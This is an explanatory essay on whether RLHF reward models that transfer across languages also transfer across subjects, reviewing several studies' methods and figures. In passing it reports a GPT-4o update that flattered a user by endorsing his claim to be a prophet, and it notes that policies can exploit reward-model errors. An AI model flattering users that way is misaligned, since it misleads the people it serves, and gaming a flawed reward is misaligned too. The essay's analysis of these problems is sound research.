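# Whether reward models that transfer across languages also transfer across tasks, and how much of RLHF's success this explains

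## What a reward model does and what it can generalise across

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities that people can recognise but would struggle to define with a rule, such as whether a summary captures an article or whether a reply is helpful. Nobody can mark every answer a model produces in training, so developers collect a limited number of judgements, fit a second model (the reward model) to them, and use its scores in place of further human marking. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made the method widely known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of several methods now used after a language model's initial training, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.

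A reward model is useful only if its scores remain accurate on answers that no labeller has seen. Usually those answers are much like the labelled ones. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) instead trained a reward model on judgements in one language and used it to improve a model answering in another, which generally worked. This result might suggest that a reward model learns a notion of quality general enough to apply to new subjects as well as new languages, and that RLHF works largely for that reason. Whether this interpretation is right depends partly on what "task" means.

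### The pipeline

A pretrained language model has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more questions like it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on prompts paired with example answers, so that it answers the question. Researchers usually use the resulting SFT model as the baseline for measuring the effects of later training.

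Next, people judge answers. Developers take a copy of the SFT model and add an output layer that reduces its internal representation of a prompt *x* and an answer *y* to a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). They train this network until its numbers agree with people's judgements. The labelled datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining. Wu and colleagues trained on 14,031 rated English summaries and 7,679 Russian ones. For dialogue, they had 22,076 English comparisons but only 2,627 Russian ones.

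In the last stage, developers use *r* to train the policy, the language model whose answers they want to improve. The policy starts as the SFT model.

### Two kinds of label, two losses

A pointwise label is a judgement of one answer on its own. In the simplest case it is binary: *z* = 1 for good and *z* = 0 for bad. The logistic function σ(*r*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*r*)) turns the score into a probability that the answer is good, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

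$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\big[\,z\log\sigma(r(x,y)) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big)\big].$$

A good answer costs little when its score is high, and a bad answer costs little when its score is low.

A pairwise label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Write *y*_w for the preferred answer and *y*_l for the other. The usual treatment borrows a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability of preferring one item depends only on the difference between two scores:

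$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer one answer on a scale of five or eight steps. According to Lambert, common practice is to discard the strength and keep only which answer they preferred.

The pointwise loss printed by Wu and colleagues differs from the standard form above. For a bad answer, the standard form has 1 − σ(*r*), but theirs has 1 − σ(1 − *r*), which equals σ(*r* − 1) and grows with the score. Training with this loss would raise the scores of bad answers along with those of good ones, so the reward model would learn to rate every answer as good. Their English summarisation model was right on 67.4% of English validation examples, against 59.5% for always guessing the more common label, so the error is almost certainly in the printed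 formula and not in the training.

### One prompt worked through

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a news report about a bridge closure. Answer A covers the closure, its cause and the reopening date. Answer B reads smoothly but gets the date wrong. Answer C is accurate but leaves out the cause. A labeller marks A good and the other two bad. When comparing the answers, the labeller ranks A above C and C above B. A half-trained reward model scores A at 2.0, B at 0.5 and C at −1.0, so it ranks B and C in the wrong order.

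| Label | Probability the reward model gives to the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A is good | σ(2.0) = 0.88 | 0.13 |
| B is bad | 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38 | 0.97 |
| C is bad | 1 − σ(−1.0) = 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A beats B | σ(1.5) = 0.82 | 0.20 |
| A beats C | σ(3.0) = 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C beats B | σ(−1.5) = 0.18 | 1.70 |

The average pointwise loss is 0.47 and the average pairwise loss is 0.65. Most of the pairwise loss comes from the inverted pair. The pointwise labels don't show which answer in that pair is better, because both are labelled bad, and the pointwise loss only lowers both scores. Adding ten to all three scores would make the pointwise losses for B and C very large but leave every pairwise loss unchanged, so this kind of constant, called a prompt offset, can't be detected from pairwise labels.

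Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Here it is two out of three. For pointwise labels, the nearest equivalent is the share of single answers that the reward model classifies correctly, using a probability of one half as the cut-off. This is also two out of three, but the items and the chance level are different. Tossing a coin gets half of all pairs right on average, while if one label is much more common than the other, always guessing that label can get well over half of single answers right.

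### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-*n*: draw *n* answers from the unchanged SFT model and return the one with the highest score,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n \,\sim\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)} r(x,y_i).$$

If the three draws are A, B and C, the procedure returns A, and it doesn't matter that the reward model ranks B and C in the wrong order. The error does harm when the sample contains both B and C but no A, because the user then gets B, which the labeller liked least. If the SFT model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, this happens in 36% of samples of three. With 64 draws, the number Wu and colleagues used, a sample would almost never lack A. The harm from a reward model's errors therefore depends on where in the ranking they fall and what the policy tends to produce, as well as how many there are.

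*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI paper that made summarisation a standard test bed, calls best-of-*n* "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this mildness. It is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. For best-of-*n*, the divergence from the SFT model is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.2 for 64 draws.

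Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket after β, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence from the SFT model, and it penalises drift from that model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early statement of the recipe, says the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy near the range of answers on which the reward model is valid. Without the penalty, the optimiser could find odd answers that score well only because the reward model's scores for them are wrong.

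For a single prompt, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_SFT(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). In the bridge example, β = 1 moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05. With β = 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues chose, the probability of A rises above 99.99%. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so these figures depend as much on the scale of the scores as on β. Real training stops well short of the optimum. The summarisation policies that Wu and colleagues trained ended up between 0.01 and 4.37 away from their SFT models in KL divergence, so some had hardly changed and others had moved further than best-of-64 sampling can.

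Best-of-*n* only selects among answers that the SFT model already gives. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change the model itself, which can make rare answers common. The reward model may then have to score answers unlike those it was trained on.

### What counts as success

Researchers in this area call the whole procedure alignment, and they usually measure its success by a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the aligned model's answer to the SFT model's answer to the same prompt. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. Wu and colleagues used two large language models as judges, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-L, and had speakers of the language judge a smaller sample. The win rate depends somewhat on the judge. When an English reward model picked among 64 English summaries, the win rate was 55.5% with PaLM-2-L as judge, 56.6% with GPT-4 and 60.9% with people.

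A win rate does not measure how large each improvement is, and it depends on the baseline, because a poor SFT model is easier to beat. It also covers less than the word "alignment" suggests. The instructions to the summarisation judges mentioned accuracy, meaning agreement with the source text, as well as coherence and coverage. The dialogue judges only had to say which response most people would prefer. Neither group was asked to judge whether a model refuses dangerous requests or admits what it does not know. People can also prefer answers that are bad for them. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o after which the model warmly endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet, and notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive. From here on, "success" means only a win rate above 50% and implies nothing about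 safety or honesty.

### Three meanings of "task"

To say that a reward model transfers to a new task can mean at least three things.

"Transfer across tasks" can refer to a change in subject matter, as when a reward model trained on judgements of chat replies has to score mathematical solutions, or one trained on news summaries has to score legal advice. Most people would understand the phrase this way, and that is what it means below.

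A reward model may have to make a different kind of judgement about the same subject. One trained to classify single summaries as good or bad may have to rank several, or one trained on comparisons may have to produce a score that is meaningful on its own.

A reward model can also be moved from one job to another, such as from scoring a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled to steering a policy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, divide the practical uses into selecting among answers at the time of use, filtering a model's output to make new training data, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. They warn that accuracy on labelled answers may not match performance in these uses.

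Wu and colleagues use the word "task" in two of these ways. When they call summarisation and dialogue their "two tasks", they mean subject matter. When they write of generalisation "within the original reward modeling task", they mean the job of scoring labelled answers, here in a language the reward model had no labels for, as opposed to the job of improving a policy. They conclude that success at scoring is necessary for improving the policy but does not fully explain it. This finding concerns transfer to a new language, not to new subject matter.

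### The question

Suppose a reward model is trained on labels in one language and subject, then used to improve a policy. The reward model transfers across languages if the policy's win rate exceeds 50% on prompts in the same subject but at least one other language. It transfers across tasks if the win rate exceeds 50% on prompts in the same language but at least one other subject. The first question is whether reward models that transfer well across languages also transfer well across tasks. The second is how much of the rise above 50%, in either case, comes from the reward model ranking unfamiliar answers correctly, and how much from something else, such as a good SFT model or a preference for longer answers.

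A reward model that transfers across languages may not transfer across tasks. Wu and colleagues motivate their experiment with the assumption that a good English answer is still good when translated into Spanish. They call this a weak assumption, and admit exceptions where culture matters. Translation preserves most of what makes an answer good, but no similar operation turns a good chat reply into a good proof. The standard of quality may change with the subject, so a reward model could handle every language in its pretraining data and still have learned nothing about what makes a proof valid.

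The 2024 experiments cannot settle this, because they varied the language and the job but kept each reward model within its own subject, either summarisation or dialogue. Comparing the two subjects doesn't help much either, because their reward models differed in both labels and base model. The summarisation models had pointwise labels and were built on mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, while the dialogue models had pairwise labels and were built on the smaller PaLM-2-XXS.

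The comparison there is with PaLM-2-L, the judge from the same family. Subject, form of label and underlying model all changed together. Reinforcement learning gave little or no improvement in dialogue, so even the reward model's job varied fully only for summaries. Wu and colleagues listed domain generalisation (transfer to new subject matter) as future work.

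## Transfer across languages

The main evidence that a reward model can work in a language for which it has no preference labels comes from Wu and colleagues. Their models are small and several generations old, but the experiment is unusually well controlled. Within each subject, they paired every reward model with every policy, so the language of the labels (the source language) and the language of the answers (the target language) varied independently.

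### The 2024 experiment

The summarisation experiments covered German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The labels came from Seahorse, a collection of summaries that people had rated on six questions. The reward models were trained only on ratings for the sixth question, which covers the other five. With one reward model and one policy per language, there were 36 combinations, 30 of which crossed languages. The dialogue experiments used English, Spanish and Russian comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats that people wrote and ranked. Each policy in the main experiment had already been trained on example answers in its own language. The underlying models were also pretrained on text in all these languages, so even a reward model trained without Turkish labels had some earlier training on Turkish.

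Wu and colleagues tried best-of-64 and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each step. On summaries, their two language-model judges agreed with people 62% to 69% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another (63% in English and 67% in Spanish).

The human judges saw only English and Spanish answers, 250 per language pair for reinforcement learning and 100 for best-of-64. All 24 summarisation win rates were above 50%, ranging from 51.9% to 69.0%. In dialogue, the English policy's win rate was 71.4% with a Spanish reward model and 67.6% with an English one. The Spanish policy's win rate was only 52.0% with an English reward model. With 100 comparisons the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the human results are too imprecise to rank the reward models, and the 52.0% is compatible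 with no improvement.

The language-model judges covered every combination and far more prompts. The win rates below are percentages for best-of-64 summaries, with PaLM-2-L as judge. Rows show the language of the reward model's labels, and columns show the language of the policy.

| | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
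| English | 56.4 | 55.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 56.3 | 55.5 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 56.7 |
| Mean | 51.4 | 50.9 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 58.8 |

Training the reward model on labels in the policy's language made no difference on average. The mean win rate was 58.7% when the languages matched and 58.8% when they did not. In 17 of the 30 cross-language pairings, the foreign reward model did better than the native one. The policy got worse in four pairings, with the Russian and Vietnamese reward models each lowering the quality of both German and English summaries.

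Nearly the whole table fits a simple additive model in which each source language and each target language contributes a fixed amount and their pairing contributes nothing. The model predicts a cell's win rate as its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean. For the German reward model on German summaries, this gives 59.4 + 51.4 − 58.8 = 52.0, and the measured win rate is 52.3. Five of the six same-language cells are within about one point of the prediction, and the Turkish cell is 2.6 points below it.

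The target language accounts for about 83% of the variation in the table, the source language for about 14%, and effects specific to a language pair for about 2%. Means range from 55.5 to 63.2 across source languages and from 50.9 to 66.5 across target languages. The improvement therefore depended much more on the policy being trained than on the reward model. One likely reason is that the baselines differed in quality. The Russian SFT model was the easiest to beat and had by far the lowest score for overlap with reference summaries (16.9, against 32.9 to 41.8 for the others), although such scores are hard to compare between languages.

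Another of their experiments also suggests that the policy matters a great deal, since best-of-64 does poorly when the policy rarely writes a good answer, even if the reward model transfers well. Wu and colleagues translated the English example summaries into each of the other five languages, trained new SFT models on the translations, and applied the same English reward model. Best-of-64 win rates against the original SFT models fell from 56.4–70.7% to 14.4–47.1%. Some of that drop came from a mismatch of style, because the datasets for different languages mix news and how-to articles in different proportions. Reinforcement learning did better, with win rates above 50% in four of the five languages.

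### Why a foreign reward model sometimes does better

Wu and colleagues suggest that when a reward model trained in another language outperforms one trained in the target language, the reason may be less overfitting. For example, if the better summaries in the Turkish training data happened to contain a certain word, a Turkish reward model may learn to favour the word itself. A Turkish policy will often produce that word, so best-of-64 will select for it. A German reward model has accidental preferences too, but for German words that a Turkish policy rarely writes. On this account, using a reward model from another language avoids some of the errors while still rewarding general quality.

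If this effect were large, the same-language cells should fall below what the row and column means predict, but only Turkish does. This test is slightly too generous because the means include the cells they are predicting. Refitting the model to only the 30 cross-language cells puts five of the same-language cells 0.1 to 1.5 points above the prediction and Turkish 3.9 points below it. With GPT-4 as judge, all six same-language cells are within one point of what the row and column means predict, and same-language reward models average 58.6%, compared with 58.4% for foreign ones.

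Reinforcement learning doesn't show the effect more clearly, even though a policy can learn to produce whatever words the reward model favours. Win rates for the reinforcement-learning summaries, as judged by GPT-4, average 59.0% with a native reward model and 58.4% with a foreign one. But most of these policies had moved less far from their SFT models than best-of-64 can, so harder training might still bring out the artefacts.

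The 17 wins out of 30 are close to the number expected if native reward models have no advantage. If the pairing of reward model and target language has no effect, the better of any two reward models does better on both languages. Each pair of languages then yields exactly one case of a foreign reward model beating the native one, for a total of 15 out of 30. The actual count is 17 with PaLM-2-L and 16 with GPT-4. The distribution of wins also fits this explanation, since no foreign reward model beat the English one on English summaries and all five beat the Russian one on Russian summaries.

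Wu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence for their account, none of them strong. They fitted a linear model that predicts a reward model's scores from only the words in each summary. It explained 65% of the variation when the reward model was scoring its own language and 63% when it was scoring another. They expected a difference in this direction, but it is tiny, and it could also arise if a reward model responds more consistently to content words in the language of its labels.

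They also found that foreign reward models won less often when the judge was the target language's own reward model rather than a large language model. For best-of-64 this was inevitable, because the target language's reward model picks the answer it scores highest, so it can't give a higher score to another model's pick from the same 64.

The third piece of evidence compares direct transfer with training on translated labels. For example, one can translate the English labelled data into Vietnamese and train a Vietnamese reward model on it, rather than apply the English reward model directly to Vietnamese summaries. Averaged over the 30 pairs, translation gave a win rate of 57.5%, against 58.8% for direct transfer. Wu and colleagues read the lower rate as weak support, since both reward models derive from the same judgements and only the translated one can pick up artefacts in the policy's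 language. They add that translation errors confound the comparison, and the results by language make that confound look serious. For Vietnamese policies, translating the German, English, Russian and Turkish labels cut the mean win rate from 59.7% to about 54%. For Turkish policies, translating the German, English, Russian and Vietnamese labels raised it from 62.8% to 64.4%. Yet translated labels should have done the most harm in Turkish, the only language where PaLM-2-L's figures suggested that a native reward model overfits.

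A simpler explanation is that some languages have better labels, or more of them. English had about 60% more rated summaries than any other language. In dialogue, the English reward model does best, then the Spanish, then the Russian, for every policy and with both language-model judges. The Russian model was trained on by far the fewest comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that English may have had more and better annotators.

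Labels can't be the whole explanation either. With the same labels, the Vietnamese reward model was the worst source for best-of-64 summaries (a mean of 55.6%) and the best for reinforcement learning (61.0%), as judged by GPT-4. In reinforcement learning, the Vietnamese and Turkish reward models moved the policies furthest, with an average KL divergence of about 2.0, compared with only 0.6 for the Russian one. How far a reward model's scores move the policy may therefore be part of what makes it a good source.

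Similarity between languages seems to matter little, at least among these six. Wu and colleagues tested whether transfer worked better between languages that share any of 123 grammatical and phonological features. No feature was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Only four were significant before the correction, when about six would be expected by chance. A reward model trained on German and English together did no better than the English one. Using a native reward model may carry a small penalty, but these data give little reason to think so. They fit better with the explanation that reward models differ in quality and keep most of that quality when the language changes.

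### Larger models and more languages

Since 2024, researchers have tested much larger models in many more languages, but they have mostly measured pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of answers without checking whether the reward model improves a policy.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* by machine-translating an English test set of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons into 23 languages, with about 2,900 pairs per language. They compared three kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has the added output layer described earlier. An implicit one scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it, which is possible after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its judgement, often with reasons.

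Every model lost accuracy outside English. The average drop was 3% for generative models and over 8% for the other two kinds, and the largest drops were 6% and more than 13%, respectively. But the models that did best in English also tended to do best in other languages, with a correlation of 0.92. The generative models included GPT-4 and others far larger than most of the explicit models, so their smaller drop may come from size or pretraining as much as from the form of the judgement.

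Among the ten best models, reasoning scores fell by 2.3 points on average, while scores in each of the other categories fell by about six. Two of the ten lost over 20 points on ordinary chat. The smaller drop in reasoning makes sense if a correct solution is still recognisably correct in translation, whereas the quality of a chat reply depends more on wording.

Translating a test may raise or lower a reward model's score, depending on how translation changes the answers. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits translation and adds tasks that only make sense in a particular language, such as judging rhymes or noticing stray words from another language in an answer. It covers 18 languages. Twelve evaluators scored between 51.0% and 76.2% overall, where guessing would give 50%. The reported average is 68.9%, but the totals printed in the paper average 66.7%.

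*MM-Eval* is also one of the few benchmarks that have been checked against actual use. Son and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model answer competition mathematics problems in many languages, writing 32 answers to each, and then had five reward models choose among the answers. The ranking on *MM-Eval* explained 85% of the variation in how often the chosen answers were right, while the English test and *M-RewardBench* were nearly useless as predictors. Five reward models and one subject are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that a small drop on a translated test does not prove successful transfer.

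By 2025 the gap on the translated test had become small. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, with reasoning written by a larger model. They report pairwise accuracies (in per cent) for three 14-billion-parameter models, namely the model they started from, an earlier version (R3) trained only on English, and the multilingual version.

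| | English test set | *M-RewardBench* (23 languages) | *MM-Eval* (18 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reward training | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| R3, about 4,000 English examples | 91.0 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| mR3, 100,000 examples in 72 languages | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 |

Most of the ability to judge answers in other languages was there before any reward training. The English examples added 1.3 points in English and nothing in other languages, while the multilingual examples helped in every language. This isn't a fair comparison of English and multilingual labels, because one set was 25 times larger than the other. It does suggest that when the starting model is already strong in many languages, little of the performance on these tests comes from a notion of quality learned from the labels and then transferred across languages.

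The results differ for older starting models. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 77.2% and 68.5% on *M-RewardBench* without reward training. RM-R1-14B, a judge from that generation trained only on English data, scored 85.5%. Here English training does seem to have improved judgement in other languages, perhaps because it taught the model how to compare two answers, a skill that would not depend on the language.

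Anugraha and colleagues also used their reward model to judge pairs for DPO training of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The policy's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2% across 23 languages, and from 49.1% to 57.3% in English. This shows that the benefit reaches many languages at once, but it is weaker evidence of transfer because the reward model had multilingual labels. A rival reward model trained on 13 languages brought the same policy to 47.0%, despite scoring almost ten points lower on *MM-Eval*.

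The most recent of these tests, *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026), adds images. It asked 22 vision-language models to choose between two answers to a question about a picture, in 25 languages. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 80.6% and 82.5% across the languages, with 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, the only one the paper classes as low-resource. Its accuracy varied much more across three kinds of request, from 60.9% for general instructions to 87.7% for mathematics. Some of the answer pairs are no doubt harder to judge than others, so this isn't a measure of transfer across tasks.

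Open models were less consistent across languages. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 69.6% in English to 62.0% in Kazakh. LLaVA-Critic-7B, which its developers trained specifically to judge answers in English, averaged 49.5%. It scored only 50.1% in English, so it had no skill on this test to transfer.

### Where transfer weakens

All six languages in the 2024 summarisation experiment have plenty of written text, and Wu and colleagues caution that the pattern might differ for source languages with less text. Later tests by Gureja and colleagues support extending this caution to target languages. Averaged over all the reward models they tested, accuracy was 68.7% in Portuguese and 62.8% in Arabic. Some explicit reward models varied far more. One built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 scored 75.5% in Portuguese, 60.9% in Hindi and 60.5% in Greek, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in all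 23 languages.

Son and colleagues found larger losses in languages that make up at most 0.1% of a standard collection of web text. Accuracy in these languages was 12.8% lower than in English on questions about the language itself and 18.4% lower on safety, where the reward model has to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Many evaluators were already below 50% on the safety pairs, so using a reward model for safety training in such a language could make the policy more likely to give harmful answers. The evaluators also scored good and bad answers more similarly in these languages.

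In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy was higher in the low-resource languages. Son and colleagues think this is because the model that wrote the test solutions made cruder, more easily spotted mistakes in those languages. The same could happen in training, where a reward model has to tell apart the answers the policy produces. This may be easier while the policy is weak and become harder as the policy improves.

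Part of the measured loss comes from the translator. Gureja and colleagues gained one to three points by switching to a better translation system. Laskar and colleagues repeated their test with two weaker translators, and the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B dropped from 68.8% to 64.4% with one and 58.1% with the other, although the ranking of the models they compared stayed the same. Translation into Kazakh is presumably worse than translation into French, so a gap in a judge's accuracy between the two languages reflects both the judge's weakness and errors that translation introduced into the answers.

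Dialects are harder to assess from these results. *M-RewardBench* and the vision-language test both treat Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese as single languages, and machine translation usually produces the standard written form. A reward model could therefore score well on Arabic and still give a low score to a good reply in Moroccan Arabic because it resembles badly written standard Arabic. Best-of-64 would then steer the policy towards the standard form even when the user had written in dialect.

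Requests that depend on culture pose a more basic problem because the right answer may differ between countries. Wu and colleagues make an exception for these requests, where they expect less transfer. Advice on how to decline a wedding invitation, for example, might be considerate in one country and rude in another. A reward model could handle both languages perfectly and still score the advice by the wrong country's standard.

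Translated benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting preferences that differ between languages, because they keep the English preference labels. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts containing concepts specific to English that would be hard to translate, which makes their benchmark a cleaner test of language but a weaker test of culture. Native speakers who judged a sample agreed with the English label 84.1% of the time in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. Filtering and correcting the data raised these figures to between 94.2% and 98.0%. Most of the disagreements were about safety, where annotators had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal, and the researchers settled them by explaining what the category was meant to test. They also found some preferences that did reverse between languages, which they say the benchmark does not test for.

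There is little evidence from tests that aren't translated. On IndoPref, an Indonesian preference test, the best mR3 model scored 74.1%, compared with 89.2% on M-RewardBench. The 15-point difference can't be attributed to culture, because the IndoPref pairs may be harder or people may agree less about them. Qwen3-14B scored 73.2% on IndoPref without reward training, and the version trained only on English scored 72.7%. Training on labels in English or in 72 languages made little difference to how well the model predicted Indonesian preferences.

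## Transfer across tasks, and whether it comes with transfer across languages

A reward model that works in a new language may still fail on a new subject, where the standard of quality can differ. As with transfer across languages, most of the evidence is pairwise accuracy, and few experiments check whether a policy improves.

### A new dataset for the same task

A mild version of the test changes the dataset but keeps the purpose of the labels. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used three collections of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained reward models on one collection and tested them on the others in the same group. The collections differ in several ways at once. People chose the better of two replies for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators graded each preference for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the answers for UltraFeedback.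 The preferred reply averages 56 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3.

As a reference point, Le and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset's original labels. The table below gives the Llama versions' pairwise accuracy (%) on the helpfulness datasets, with training data in rows and test data in columns.

| | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
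|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

On each dataset's test, the reward model trained on that dataset did best. Accuracy averaged 76.4% when the training and test datasets matched and 68.3% when they did not, and the Qwen versions lost slightly more (76.0% against 67.3%). In Wu and colleagues' experiment, matching the language gave no such advantage. The additive model that fitted their language table underpredicts accuracy here by three to seven points in every case where the datasets match.

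The loss was smaller for harmlessness. The average loss across both groups of datasets and both model families was 5.2 points, which implies a loss of only about two points on the harmlessness datasets.

The main experiments asked whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues trained a small reward model (the teacher) on half of a dataset, used its predictions to relabel the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model (the student) on those predictions. They measured how much the student improved on the teacher, both on the source dataset *S* and on a new dataset *T*. A further measure, the net transfer score, takes the gain on the new dataset and subtracts any loss on the source:

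$$\text{NTS} = \big[A_{\text{student}}(T)-A_{\text{teacher}}(T)\big]-\max\big(0,\;A_{\text{teacher}}(S)-A_{\text{student}}(S)\big),$$

where *A* is pairwise accuracy. For example, one existing method, SEAM, has the strong model write out reasons and the weak model choose the label. With Llama models and HelpSteer3 as the source, it raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 53.0% to 62.9% but lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.0% to 58.4%, for a net score of −5.7. Because these measures are all relative to the teacher, a positive score can also hide a poor reward model. Ordinary training on the same source took the student from 53.0% to 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, which counts as positive transfer but is barely better than guessing.

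Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pulls the student's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset and away from more general ones learned in pretraining. Their remedy, representation anchoring, adds a penalty to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\,\overline{\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2}.$$

Here *h* is the student's representation of a token in an answer, *h*₀ is the same token's representation in a frozen copy of the starting model, *d* is the number of dimensions, and the bar denotes an average over the answer's tokens. The penalty applies to both answers in a pair. With Llama and HelpSteer3, anchoring raised the student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and on UltraFeedback from 68.7% to 71.8%. It also helped on HelpSteer3 itself. Across both families and all the datasets, anchoring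 was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons.

The strongest penalty kept the representations closest to those of the starting model but gave lower accuracy than the weakest one. Anchoring also failed in one case. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of its much smaller teacher, and changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not fix this. The teacher's labels can't be the main cause, because the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the original labels scored only 58.4%.

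The averages suggest that drifting representations explain a fairly small part of the loss. An ordinary student was 6.4 points less accurate on a new dataset than a reward model trained on that dataset's original labels. Anchoring reduced this gap to 5.5 points, and training on the source dataset's original labels without anchoring reduced it to 5.2. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference between the datasets. Le and colleagues don't claim that drift is the only cause. The task stayed the same in these comparisons, so we can reasonably expect larger losses when it changes.

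### From mathematics to code and safety

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, give a small but direct example of changing the subject matter. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, and trained it as a generative reward model that chooses between two answers, using reinforcement learning to reward correct choices. They tested it on RewardBench, the English test set that Gureja and colleagues translated to make *M-RewardBench*. Accuracies are in per cent.

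| | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Trained on mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Code added | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Safety added | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

The last two rows appear to add subjects one at a time, so only the second row is a clean test of transfer. Training on mathematics raised accuracy on code by 4.8 points and lowered accuracy on safety by 3.0. Adding code to the training then raised accuracy on code by only another 1.8 points. The gain from mathematics is more likely to come from a skill it shares with code than from a general improvement in comparing answers, which should have raised accuracy on safety too. Mathematics and code both require the judge to follow a sequence of steps and find the one that fails, while safety judgements depend more on what the user intends and whether a refusal is appropriate. However,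 the figures have no margins of error, and the loss on safety is small enough that the experiment needs to be repeated.

The mathematics of training allows for both outcomes. Let *g*_d be the gradient of the loss on subject *d*, which is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase that loss fastest. Training moves the parameters a small distance the other way. To a first approximation, a step of size η on subject *d* changes the loss on another subject *e* by

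$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_e \approx -\eta\, g_e\cdot g_d.$$

Training on one subject also improves the other if their gradients point in similar directions, and worsens it if they point in opposing directions. A comparison and its translation should be judged the same way, so their gradients should usually align in a model that represents both languages similarly. There is no such reason to expect the gradients for mathematics and safety to align.

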